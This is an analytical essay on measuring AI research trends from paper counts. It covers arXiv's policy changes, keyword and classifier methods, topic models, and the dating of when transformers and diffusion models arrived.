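| 31 October 2025 | Computer-science reviews and position papers need proof of peer-reviewed acceptance | A drop of up to 8% in computer science and up to half in cs.CY, then a partial recovery |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author | Fewer first-time submitters |
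| May 2026 | One-year bans for unchecked AI output | Probably a small drop |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers per calendar month | Fewer papers from the most prolific submitters |

The October 2025 rule matters most for topic counts. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers without new research results "fast and easy to write". Elazar and Antoniak estimated that about 12,000 of the computer-science papers of 2025 were reviews, which gives the 8 percent in the table. The share was 49 percent in cs.CY (computers and society), 16 percent in cs.AI, 9 percent in cs.CL, 6 percent in cs.LG and 2 percent in cs.CV.

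The rule could greatly reduce the number of AI safety papers posted to arXiv. Elazar and Antoniak used OpenAlex, an online research catalogue, to look up the papers in their study, and about 60 percent of those under its topic "Safety Research" were reviews. A drop in safety papers after October 2025 could therefore come entirely from the rule. Some of the missing papers will appear later, once a journal or conference has accepted them.

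However, part of the drop may have come before October 2025, if some moderators had already become stricter. According to The Decoder, arXiv says that it never officially accepted reviews and position papers and that moderators had let them in at their own discretion.

Before January 2026, a new author could qualify to submit to arXiv with an academic email address. The new endorsement rule should mostly keep out people with no contacts in the field. Newcomers with an established co-author can ask that person to submit, and their papers will appear as before.

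arXiv bans authors for a year if their papers contain obvious unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence". After the ban, some authors can submit only papers that have passed peer review, typically for their first three submissions. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the bans at scale. Careful users of AI will rarely leave such evidence, so the direct effect on volume is probably small.

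CERN Courier also reports that rejection rates have risen, and that the number of submissions on hold has risen even faster. Because moderators now keep more papers out, the number posted on arXiv probably understates how fast people are writing them.

### Why the total rose despite the cap

The limit of two submissions a month took effect on 1 October 2026, and submissions reached a record that month.

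Growth of 40 percent a year is nearly 3 percent a month, which alone would have raised the total from 40,363 to about 41,500. October is also usually a busy month in computer science. The 42,152 submissions were therefore about as many as one would expect without a cap.

Few people were likely to reach the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a "relatively small proportion of authors" submitted many of the low-quality papers. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit five. A strict cap of two per person would remove 60 of the 1,160 papers, or about 5 percent. The usual growth from September to October could hide most of a drop that size.

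The cap is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi notes that paper mills could too.

The cap may also have stopped some papers that moderators would have rejected. Rejected submissions count toward an author's limit, but the official totals seem to include few of them, since Contaldi found about 97 percent of September's total in the public records. If the cap mainly discouraged such papers, it reduced moderators' work without lowering the total much.

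An analyst can test these explanations with the Kaggle copy of arXiv's records, which names each paper's submitter, by counting how many people posted more than two papers a month before and after October 2026. If the same groups post as many papers as before but under more submitters' names, their members are taking turns submitting.

### Corrections and where they fail

The simplest correction is to use each topic's share of papers, which stays the same when posting grows at the same rate in every topic. Shares can be badly misleading when posting changes more in some topics than in others, as it can under the review rule. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, 80 of them reviews, and one topic in it has 100 papers, 50 of them reviews. If all the reviews disappear, the topic's share falls from 10 percent to 5.4 percent (50 of 920 papers), even though nobody has stopped working on it.

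Removing reviews from every year of the series, including the years before the rule, fixes this particular problem. Titles and abstracts are enough to identify reviews. Elazar and Antoniak's classifier, which uses them, scored 92 percent on a combined measure of precision and recall when tested on papers they had labelled by hand. A cruder filter could look for words such as "survey", "overview" and "systematic review".

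Reviews are hard to identify in cs.CY because many papers there combine an argument, a literature review and some data. Excluding reviews would also leave most AI-written papers in the count. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that in 2025 there were almost six times as many AI-written papers among non-reviews as among reviews.

Dividing a field's growth by that of a comparison field can remove changes that affect all of arXiv. The comparison field should have the same rules but no boom of its own. If cs.AI grew sixfold while other categories doubled, it grew threefold relative to them. This method assumes that posting and writing habits changed at the same pace in both fields. Elazar and Antoniak found that AI writing spread earlier and faster in computer science than in mathematics, so a comparison with mathematics would leave some of the AI-writing effect in the result. Physics is a poor comparison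 for changes in the fraction of papers posted to arXiv, because physicists adopted arXiv long before computer scientists did.

Counting distinct authors instead of papers removes growth that comes only from the same people writing more. If papers double but authors rise by only 10 percent, most of the growth is in papers per author. This is probably the most useful check on the surge of 2026, and it needs only public records.

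The main difficulty in counting authors is telling apart people with similar names. When Elazar and Antoniak checked 20 author profiles in OpenAlex, they found errors in nine, mostly because the catalogue had merged different people. The count rises without any additional research when papers list more authors, or when researchers who have worked in the field for years start posting. According to CERN Courier, some submitters add people as authors without their knowledge.

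The last correction is to count accepted conference papers, as Sutton and Gong did, whether or not they are on arXiv. This removes f and filters out many thin papers. But the figures arrive months late, and organizers can change them by accepting a larger fraction of submissions or adding a new track. A young conference can also grow faster than its subject. ICLR went from 67 submissions in 2013 to 647 in 2017, and much of that rise must have come from authors choosing a new venue. It's safer to follow a fixed group of conferences and record submissions and acceptances separately.

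## Measuring how much research a topic receives

arXiv's categories are too broad for most questions about research directions. Papers on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests appear in cs.CL, cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CY and cs.CR (cryptography and security), and none of these contains only such papers. Methods spread across categories too. An early analysis of arXiv papers by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found deep learning diffusing rapidly across computer science. To count the papers on a topic, someone has to decide which papers belong to it, and with hundreds of thousands of papers a program has to make most of those decisions. Analysts use keyword rules, trained classifiers, topic models or labels written by a language model.

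### Keyword rules

A keyword rule flags every paper whose title or abstract contains any term on a list. In April 2017 the machine-learning researcher Karpathy published *A Peek at Trends in Machine Learning*, which applied the idea of Google Trends (entering a word to see how its use changes over time) to arXiv.

In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) searched 418,000 computer-science and statistics papers posted between January 2018 and early September 2023 for "language model", "foundation model" and the names of ten models, such as BERT, GPT-4 and LLaMA. They left out OPT, Claude and BLOOM because those words returned too many unrelated papers. The search found 16,979 papers.

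Such a rule takes very little computation, and anyone can repeat it. It can flag papers that don't belong to the topic and miss papers that do, so checking it requires measuring both precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of flagged papers that belong to the topic, and recall is the fraction of papers on the topic that the rule flags.

One of Movva's team read a random sample of 169 flagged papers and judged 153 definitely relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant. If only the definitely relevant papers count, precision is about 91 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

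Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed papers are among the 401,000 that the rule did not flag. If only 1 percent of those were about language models, the rule would have missed about 4,000 papers, and its recall would be 79 percent. A random sample of 169 unflagged papers would contain only one or two of them, so a decent estimate would require reading well over a thousand abstracts. Movva and colleagues did a narrower check: they read 50 abstracts that mention less common models and found another of their keywords in every one.

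With both numbers, an analyst can correct the result:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

The true share of papers on a topic equals the flagged share times precision divided by recall. If a rule flags 10 percent of papers with 90 percent precision and 75 percent recall, the true share is 12 percent. If the ratio of precision to recall stays constant over time, an uncorrected trend has the wrong level but the right growth rate. Reading separate samples from early and late years is a useful way to check whether the ratio has changed.

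### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people first label a few hundred papers by hand. A program converts each paper into numbers, often an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then learns to weight these numbers to reproduce the human labels, and applies the same weights to all the other papers. Labelling takes days, but running the classifier costs almost nothing. People usually check the classifier by comparing its answers with human labels on papers it did not train on.

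*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, reports poor results from a small training set. People rated 445 papers from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). A standard classifier trained on four fifths of the papers reached a weighted kappa of only 0.43 on the rest.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 10 percent of papers as relevant and agree on 90 percent of all papers. They would agree on 82 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 more than one between 4 and 5.

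Only nine of the 445 papers had the top rating, so the classifier had very few examples of it. A yes-or-no question would probably have worked better. Classifiers also become outdated, because one trained on abstracts from 2022 had no examples of terms that researchers coined in 2025, so the test sample should include recent papers.

### Topic models

A topic model needs no labels, because it finds groups of similar papers by itself. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which uses only word counts and ignores the order of the words. It treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. The chance that a given word in paper d is w is

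p(w | d) = Σ p(w | k) × p(k | d),

where the sum runs over all topics k. Take a paper that is 70 percent robotics and 30 percent language. If "grasp" makes up 2 percent of the words in the robotics topic and 0.01 percent in the language topic, it should make up about 1.4 percent of the words in this paper. The algorithm starts with only the actual counts, and it adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit those counts well. The analyst chooses the number of topics in advance and names each one afterwards from its most typical words.

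Newer topic models group embeddings instead. Movva and colleagues turned each abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, reduced these to two while keeping similar papers close together, and grouped neighbouring papers. GPT-4 suggested a name for each group. The team read 25 papers per group to check that they belonged together and corrected any names that were wrong.

Grouping papers by topic takes fairly little computing, and most of the work goes into choosing settings and checking the groups. A common problem is that the groups don't match the question. When Movva and colleagues asked for 30 groups, papers about stereotypes in language models ended up in the same group as papers about detecting hate speech. With 50, several groups covered languages that have little training data. They settled on 40. A count of research on stereotypes would have been different with 30 groups.

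No kind of topic model is best in every case. In *AutoCluster, AutoTopicModeling, AutoTrendAnalysis*, Abolfadl, Abla and colleagues (2026) split 50,000 arXiv computer-science papers into four clusters and tried four kinds of topic model on each. They scored the models by whether a topic's main words tend to occur together, and three of the four kinds each scored highest in at least one cluster.

People can check a topic model by sorting a sample of papers into its topics by hand. In the survey by Kostikova and colleagues, two annotators did this for 60 arXiv papers. They agreed with each other more (kappa of 0.71) than with the model (0.55 to 0.59).

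### Labels written by a language model

The analyst can also give a language model a definition of the topic with each title and abstract, and ask for a label. Kostikova and colleagues tested three models and three versions of the instructions on their hand-rated papers. The table shows the weighted kappa between model and human ratings; between pairs of human raters, it was 0.75.

| Model | No rating criteria | With criteria | With criteria and examples |
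| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Defining each rating helped a great deal, but adding examples helped little. When Llama was wrong, it was usually off by one rating, and it overstated how much a paper discussed limitations more often than it understated this. Current models should do better than these 2024 ones, but this sample could show little of the improvement because agreement between the human raters is only 0.75.

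Labelling every paper costs more than searching for keywords. To save money, Kostikova and colleagues first used 90 keywords to narrow about 247,000 papers to 64,110, then used Llama to rate only those. Llama found no mention of language models in 19 percent of them, so counting keyword matches alone would have inflated the total.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups papers by their embeddings and uses ChatGPT only to name the groups, because assigning topics with a language model was slow and produced unstable labels. A fixed list of allowed labels would probably prevent much of the instability, since the model could no longer label one paper "AI agents" and the next "agentic systems". Switching to a newer model may also cause a break in the trend data unless the analyst relabels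 the older papers with it.

### Why raw counts mislead

In a growing field, almost every topic gets more papers each year. Measuring a topic's share of all papers removes this general growth. The arXiv papers that Kostikova and colleagues collected from cs.CL, cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CV show the difference between a topic's paper count and its share.

| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model keyword | Share |
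| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 52,642 | 5,726 | 10.9% |
| 2023 | 66,179 | 13,361 | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 85,645 | 27,700 | 32.3% |

The number of papers with a keyword grew 4.8-fold in two years, but the whole set grew 1.6-fold, so the share only tripled.

A topic's share also depends on the total it is measured against, so it can fall even as the number of papers on the topic grows. Papers about generalization (whether a model copes with material unlike its training data) fell from around 35 percent of arXiv papers on language-model limitations in 2022 to 20 percent, which Kostikova and colleagues report as a statistically significant decline. But the number of papers on limitations grew at least 28-fold over the period, so the number about generalization must have grown roughly 16-fold.

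Rankings by change in share can also depend on whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Movva and colleagues ranked 12 arXiv categories by the ratio of their share of language-model papers in 2023 to their share in 2018–2022. Computers and Society (cs.CY) came first, rising 20-fold from 0.8 to 16 percent, and Computation and Language (cs.CL) came last, rising from 29 to 55 percent. But cs.CL gained more percentage points, 26 compared with 15 for cs.CY. Ratios favour topics that start near zero, so it helps to report both measures.

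### "LLM", "AI" and "agent" in software engineering

Shape of Code (2026), a blog about software engineering, shows how much can depend on the words in a rule. Its author downloaded the records of 15,899 papers posted in cs.SE, arXiv's software-engineering category, since January 2022. The author then plotted the percentage of each month's papers that matched three rules, ignoring capital letters:

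- "llm" or "large language model"
- "ai" as a separate word, or "artificial intellig"
- "agent"

The full phrase "large language model" peaked in titles at the end of 2024. The abbreviation "LLM" may have peaked in titles at the end of 2025, around the time the language-model terms levelled off in abstracts. But the percentage of papers matching at least one of the three rules in the title or abstract reached 70 percent in February 2026. The author calculated that it would reach 100 percent in about 18 months at the same rate of growth, but expects growth to slow. Someone who tracked only the full phrase in titles would therefore have reported a decline while the combined percentage was still rising more than a year later.

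The blog calls the 70 percent "LLM related", but the rules don't measure exactly that. Six invented titles show the possible errors. The AI rule, as printed in the post, matches "AI" only when there is a space before it and a space, comma, full stop or closing bracket after it.

| Invented title | LLM rule | AI rule | Agent rule | About language models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Agents for Fixing Bugs | yes | no | yes | yes |
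| AI Agents for Code Review | no | no | yes | yes |
| How Do Developers Use AI Tools? | no | yes | no | yes |
| Trust in AI-Assisted Programming | no | no | no | yes |
| Testing ChatGPT on Java Exercises | no | no | no | yes |
| Agent-Based Simulation of Traffic Software | no | no | yes | no |

Three of the four titles flagged by the combined rule are relevant, so its precision is 75 percent. It finds three of the five relevant titles, so its recall is 60 percent. The flagged share is 4/6, and multiplying it by precision divided by recall (0.75/0.60) gives the true share of 5/6. Searching the abstracts as well would recover many of the missed papers, because the phrase "large language model" usually appears in the abstract of a paper about ChatGPT, but it would also include more papers that mention AI only in passing. Nobody seems to have read a sample of the real papers to find out whether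 missed papers or false matches are more common.

The choice of papers can affect the result even more than the choice of keywords. Shape of Code's *LLMs and doing software engineering research* (September 2023) estimated that language models would feature in about 3 percent of that year's software-engineering papers. The estimate was based on a literature review that had found 160 such papers up to the end of July, and on an assumed total of 10,000 papers a year in the field. Movva and colleagues found language-model keywords in 19 percent of arXiv's cs.SE papers in 2023. Their keywords are broad, but the gap is probably mainly because people working on language models are far more likely to post on arXiv than other software-engineering researchers.

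### How keyword counts go wrong over time

Many technical terms have other meanings, so a keyword search also counts unrelated papers. "Transformer" can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment, "diffusion" can mean the spread of heat, rumours or innovations, and "agent" is an older term in economics. The unrelated papers are fairly steady from year to year, so they make a topic's relative growth look smaller. Suppose that 2 percent of papers always use "diffusion" in an older sense, while papers on image-generating diffusion models rise from 0.1 to 8 percent. The true increase is 80-fold, but a search for "diffusion" shows a rise from 2.1 to 10 percent, which is less than fivefold. Searching for a longer phrase such as "diffusion model" removes most of the problem. Limiting the search to certain categories also helps, since "transformer" in cs.CL rarely means the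 electrical kind.

Names also change while the research continues. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that the largest AI topic of the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, which then gradually lost its lead. Researchers went on to build larger neural networks under names such as "deep neural network". The safest approach is to put all the known names into one rule and, whenever a new name appears, add it and rerun the rule on every year.

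A method can become so common that abstracts stop naming it. Suppose that 40 percent of papers use a method in both 2022 and 2026, but the share of those papers that name it in the abstract falls from 90 to 60 percent. A keyword search with no false matches would then find the method in 36 percent of all papers in 2022 and 24 percent in 2026. Mentions of "LLM" in software-engineering abstracts have levelled off, which could be an early case of this or could mean that interest has stopped growing. Reading a couple of hundred recent abstracts that the keyword rule did not flag would help to show which, and searching the full text of papers would help more.

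Keyword counts overstate research on a topic when researchers attach a fashionable word to work they would have done anyway. The 15 "somewhat relevant" papers in the sample from Movva and colleagues used a keyword correctly, but only as an example in research about something else. Rating relevance on a scale handles this better than a yes-or-no rule. In the survey by Kostikova and colleagues, a rating of 2 meant that a paper mentioned a limitation of language models only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. The team counted only papers rated 3 or higher, which gave 14,648 papers on limitations. Including those rated 2 would have given 39,369.

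### Which topics have grown

Movva and colleagues compared language-model papers from 2023 with those from 2018–2022. Applications of language models and ChatGPT grew fastest, from 0.9 to 7 percent of the papers. Part of that growth comes from the method, because "ChatGPT" was one of the keywords and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. The share on societal implications quadrupled, while the share on "BERT & Embeddings" shrank. About half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-authored a paper listed or cross-listed in cs.CL, so much of the growth came from people moving in from other fields or just starting out.

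Kostikova and colleagues sorted their set of papers on limitations into topics using two methods, which shows how much the results depend on the method. One method grouped embeddings and put each paper in at most one topic. The other used a language model to propose topics and then decide which ones applied to each paper. The methods agreed on the direction of the trend for six of the eight arXiv topics they shared. The table includes five of those eight topics.

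| Topic | One topic per paper | Several topics per paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining text with images or sound | Rising | Rising |
| Security risks | Rising | Rising |
| Reasoning | Flat | Flat |
| Social bias | Flat | Falling |
| Long inputs | Falling | Flat |

The largest topic was social bias when each paper was assigned one topic, but trustworthiness when papers could have several. The rise in security research therefore seems well supported, but the supposed decline in research on bias does not.

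Xue and colleagues sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences, spanning 2020 to 2025, into more than 300 topics. They found rapid growth in work on safety, agents, and reasoning across text and images. Work on machine translation and graph neural networks was flat or declining, while work on video generation and answering questions about images had levelled off after a peak in 2023–2024. Papers that introduce or study benchmarks rose from 10 percent of the total in 2022 to 18 percent in 2025.

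The benchmark figures are shares, but the study measured each topic's growth with raw counts:

growth per year = (papers in 2025 / papers in 2023)^(1/2) − 1

The data for 2025 were incomplete, with 18,145 papers against 20,944 in 2023, so a topic with a constant share of papers would seem to shrink by 7 percent a year. For the computer-vision conferences, which had 2,871 papers in 2025 and 4,509 in 2023, the same effect would be 20 percent a year. Missing papers may entirely explain the levelling off in video generation. Growth in safety and agents is more believable, because missing papers would have made it look smaller. The beginning of the series has a similar problem, with only 264 papers from the main machine-learning conferences in 2020 and 4,703 in 2021.

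*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this by aiming for about 1,500 papers per field and year. It too found that the topics emerging between 2019 and 2024 were mainly in vision and language models, while several older machine-learning topics declined.

### Is research concentrating on fewer topics?

Zhou, Pan and Ke studied how evenly AI research spreads over its topics. They fitted a 150-topic model to 494,311 papers published from 1990 to 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. The model was a variant of LDA in which the mix of topics can depend on a paper's year and type. Over the period, 45 topics gained popularity, 71 were stable and 34 declined.

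To measure inequality between topics they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n topics whose shares s₁ to sₙ add up to 1, it is

G = Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n,

where the sum runs over all pairs of topics in both orders. It is 0 if all topics are the same size and approaches 1 if a single topic has nearly all the papers. Four topics with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the papers have a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

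Inequality between the AI topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou, Pan and Ke suggest that deep learning, which took off around that time, has overshadowed other subjects.

This kind of result depends on how the model divides papers into topics. If it split the 70 percent topic above into seven topics of 10 percent each, there would be ten equal topics and the coefficient would drop from 0.45 to 0, even though the papers were the same. Zhou, Pan and Ke report that their results held with 100 and 200 topics, which is reassuring, though all three versions use the same algorithm.

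The fall in inequality before 2012 is less convincing than the rise after it. The model learned its topics from all years at once, and most of the papers are recent, so most of the topics probably describe recent work. Papers from 1990 would fall into the few topics that fit them, making the early years look concentrated whatever people were studying. The same effect should make later years look more evenly spread, so it can't explain why inequality rose. Fitting a separate model to each period, with the same number of topics, would be a useful test.

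The data also stop a year before ChatGPT's release. Kostikova and colleagues found that around 80 percent of cs.CL papers involved language models by early 2025, which suggests that research on language has become more concentrated since. Sorting those papers by method puts them in one enormous topic, but they cover subjects from translation to law, so sorting them by subject may show more variety than before.

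## Dating the arrival of transformers, diffusion models and reasoning models

Transformers, diffusion models and reasoning models each changed the focus of much AI research, and each has a fairly clear starting date, so they are useful for testing how soon a new method shows up in paper counts. The registration lag is the time between a method's first public appearance and the date on which a stated counting rule flags it.

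### A rule for dating a method

A rule that other people can repeat produces three dates:

- The start is the month in which the first paper on the method, or the first product that uses it, became public.
- The share date is the first period in which the topic's share of papers reaches a set level.
- The growth date is the first period in which the share is at least a set multiple of the share one period earlier.

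If n(t) of the N(t) papers in period t are about the topic, its share is s(t) = n(t)/N(t). The share date is the first t with s(t) ≥ a. The growth date is the first t with s(t) ≥ g × s(t − 1) and n(t) ≥ m. Without the minimum m, a rise from one paper to three could set the growth date. The registration lag is the time from the start to either date.

For yearly counts of several thousand papers, a = 1 percent, g = 2 and m = 50 are sensible starting values. They are arbitrary, so the analyst should fix them before looking at the series and then report how other values change the dates.

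Deciding when a method arrived takes some judgment. Diffusion models date from 2015 if one counts from the first paper, or from 2020 if one counts from the paper that made the method competitive. Reasoning models were available as a product before anyone had fully described the method. Databases can't settle such questions, and some contain errors. The archived Papers with Code entry *Transformer* lists 14,004 papers that use the method but dates its introduction to 2000, 17 years too early. The date is probably a placeholder for a missing value.

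### How the date moves with the threshold

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) provides a good series for testing different thresholds. Zhu and Rzeszotarski searched the full text of 7,650 papers for "language model" and the abbreviations "LLM" and "PLM" (pre-trained language model). The papers were from ten meetings of three language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, between July 2020 and December 2023. The share of papers with at least one match rose from 35 to 84 percent.

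| Threshold | First meeting above it | Share at that meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | EMNLP, November 2020 | 45% |
| 50% | NAACL, June 2021 | 50.1% |
| 60% | NAACL, July 2022 | 64% |
| 70% | ACL, July 2023 | 74% |
| 80% | EMNLP, December 2023 | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 80 percent moves the estimated date when language models took over the field by three years, so someone could choose a threshold that supports the date they already favor.

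The date when the share passed 50 percent is also fragile, because the share fell back to 47 percent at the next meeting, in August 2021. Requiring two consecutive meetings above 50 percent moves the date to November 2021, but an observer could have confirmed that only six months later, at the May 2022 meeting.

Language models never meet the growth rule in this series, because it requires a doubling and their largest relative rise between consecutive meetings was 28 percent. A method can take over a field through small, steady gains, and in that case only the share date will mark its arrival.

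Zhu and Rzeszotarski also counted how often each paper used the terms. In 2020 and 2021, the average number of mentions per paper grew about as fast as the share of papers that used the terms. By the end of 2023, the average was 168 percent higher than the share alone would predict. Both counts are correct, but they would lead to different dates because the number of papers rose smoothly from 2020, while the number of mentions began to change sharply in 2022.

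### Yearly counts from five conferences

The widest set of topic counts that covers all three methods comes from conferences. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 by ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer-vision conference CVPR. They used a program to extract key phrases from each paper's title and, where available, the authors' keywords. They then merged variants of the same phrase and counted papers per topic and year.

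Dividing their counts of papers on diffusion models by the yearly totals gives the following shares.

| Year | All papers | Diffusion papers | Share | Share relative to the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 8,733 | 128 | 1.5% | |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 757 | 6.2% | 4.3 times |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 1,696 | 11.8% | 1.9 times |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 2,101 | 10.6% | 0.9 times |

Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year contained a language-model phrase. The count rose to 944 in 2023 (7.8 percent of the total) and 3,720 in 2025 (18.8 percent). Papers with the keyword "reasoning" increased from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025.

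Khanbayov and Kurban call such jumps phase transitions, in which a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years. They also test whether the jumps can be predicted, with modest success. They contrast these jumps with the steady growth of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its papers increased from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, mostly because the conferences themselves grew, and its share of all papers rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent.

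The size of a jump depends heavily on the label. The narrower label "large language models" covers only 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, language models have arrived by 2025 only under the broad phrase. The study also seems to have merged variants incompletely, since its popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics.

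Large language models seem to arrive suddenly in 2023 partly because the label was new. Research on language models had already been growing for years. Khanbayov and Kurban found only five papers labelled "large language models" at ACL in 2022, but Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that 407 of 700 papers at the same meeting mentioned language models somewhere in the text. Many of those 407 papers surely used smaller models such as BERT, and others mentioned language models only in passing.

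According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the number of arXiv papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 to 8.58 a day after the release of ChatGPT, a 21-fold increase. Part of this increase reflects a change in terminology, since some of those papers would have used the term "pre-trained language model" a year earlier.

More recently, authors have begun to use narrower terms than "LLMs". *AI Research Is Eating Itself* (2026), a blog post about arXiv abstracts, remarks that nobody writes "we study LLMs" any more and that authors name agents, reasoning or safety instead. The count for a broad term can therefore fall while research on all the topics it covers grows.

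Khanbayov and Kurban say they counted only main-track papers, but their total for ACL 2023 is 3,113, while Zhu and Rzeszotarski collected 1,074 from that meeting's main proceedings. The larger figure probably includes papers from companion volumes or workshops. If so, the yearly shares give ACL too much weight, which would tend to raise language models' share and lower that of diffusion models.

A paper's conference year can also differ from the year when the research was done. Because of submission deadlines, the 2022 counts cover work finished between about September 2021 and May 2022. This matters when judging whether the papers came before or after an event such as a product launch.

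### Transformers

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once. *Transformers in Vision* (Khan, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) explains the mechanism, which is called self-attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query with the key of every word, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a trained network might give "cat" a large weight when it updates "it".

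Researchers at Google posted the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in June 2017. In October 2018 Google followed with BERT, a transformer that learns by guessing the 15 percent of words hidden from a text, using the context on both sides. Other researchers could then adapt the trained model to their own task with fairly little labelled data.

*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) tracked the types of network used in papers in arXiv's cs.CL category from 2013 to 2022, using a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract. Recurrent networks peaked at 43 percent in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022, while transformers rose from 0 to 47 percent. Much of the shift happened gradually between 2018 and 2020.

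Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also tested a formal detection rule, based on the share of papers each quarter whose method assumed a recurrent network. The rule flagged the first quarter in which this share, after smoothing, stayed more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row. That was the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper. They describe the signal as anticipating the breakthrough.

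It is doubtful that the early 2016 date marks the arrival of transformers. About 61 percent of the papers assumed recurrence in that quarter, compared with an average of about 20 percent before, so the rule had detected the rise of recurrent networks. It would have flagged the same quarter even if nobody had invented the transformer. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings, and about three quarters of them produced a date, always between early 2015 and early 2016. The result is therefore stable, but that doesn't show that the date belongs to transformers. Dating their arrival requires counting the papers that use them.

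Counting the word "transformer" is a poor way to date the method's arrival, because authors seldom put in a title what everybody uses. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found the word in only about a quarter of the papers that had abandoned recurrence, though some of those papers used older statistical methods and had no reason to mention it. Khanbayov and Kurban's label "transformer" grew only modestly and unevenly during years when the method became standard in most of the field.

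Searches for "transformer" also return papers about electrical transformers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) excluded everything before 2017 for this reason, but still found no relation between citations of papers on the term and the history of the technology. In addition, nobody tracking the field in real time could have chosen "transformer" as a search term before June 2017.

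Citation measures take even longer. The CD index, a common measure of how disruptive a paper is, compares later papers that cite the paper but not its predecessors with those that cite both, usually over five years. For a paper from June 2017, the five-year result is not available until the second quarter of 2022.

In language research, the count rose at about the same time as recognition, from 2018 to 2020. This was almost unavoidable, because the people who recognized the method also wrote the papers. *D3* (2022), a dataset of computer-science papers, shows a similar pattern, with "bert" and "transformer" rare in abstracts from 2017 and frequent in those from 2021. The count rose well before the general public recognized the method. Transformers were already in nearly half of the relevant cs.CL papers in 2022, and most people first encountered one when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end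 of that November.

Transformers reached computer vision about three years after language. In October 2020 a Google team posted the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and treats them like the words of a sentence. By January 2021 Khan and colleagues had posted a survey of transformers in vision on arXiv, with a chart showing rapid growth in keyword use. The State of AI Report, an annual review by two investors, had predicted in 2020 that transformers would spread to vision, and its 2021 edition listed the prediction as fulfilled, according to VentureBeat. *Transformers Take Over*, a review of 2021 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described transformers as a multipurpose tool for deep learning.

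The same company's *AI's Eyes Evolve* counted well over 17,000 papers on vision transformers in 2022. That seems too high for papers mainly about the subject, as it would equal a quarter of all computer-science articles on arXiv that year. The figure probably includes every paper that mentions the term. Still, the biggest rise seems to have come in 2021 and 2022, so the number of papers on vision transformers grew as the field recognized their importance, or slightly later.

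### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

As a falls from near 1 to near 0, the image x changes from resembling the original to being almost pure noise. The network takes x and the noise level as input and learns to estimate the noise ε. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

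Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in March 2015, but the images were not competitive and few people followed up on the work. In June 2020 Ho, Jain and Abbeel posted a simpler version that produced high-quality images. The public found out about diffusion in 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April and the free model Stable Diffusion came out in August.

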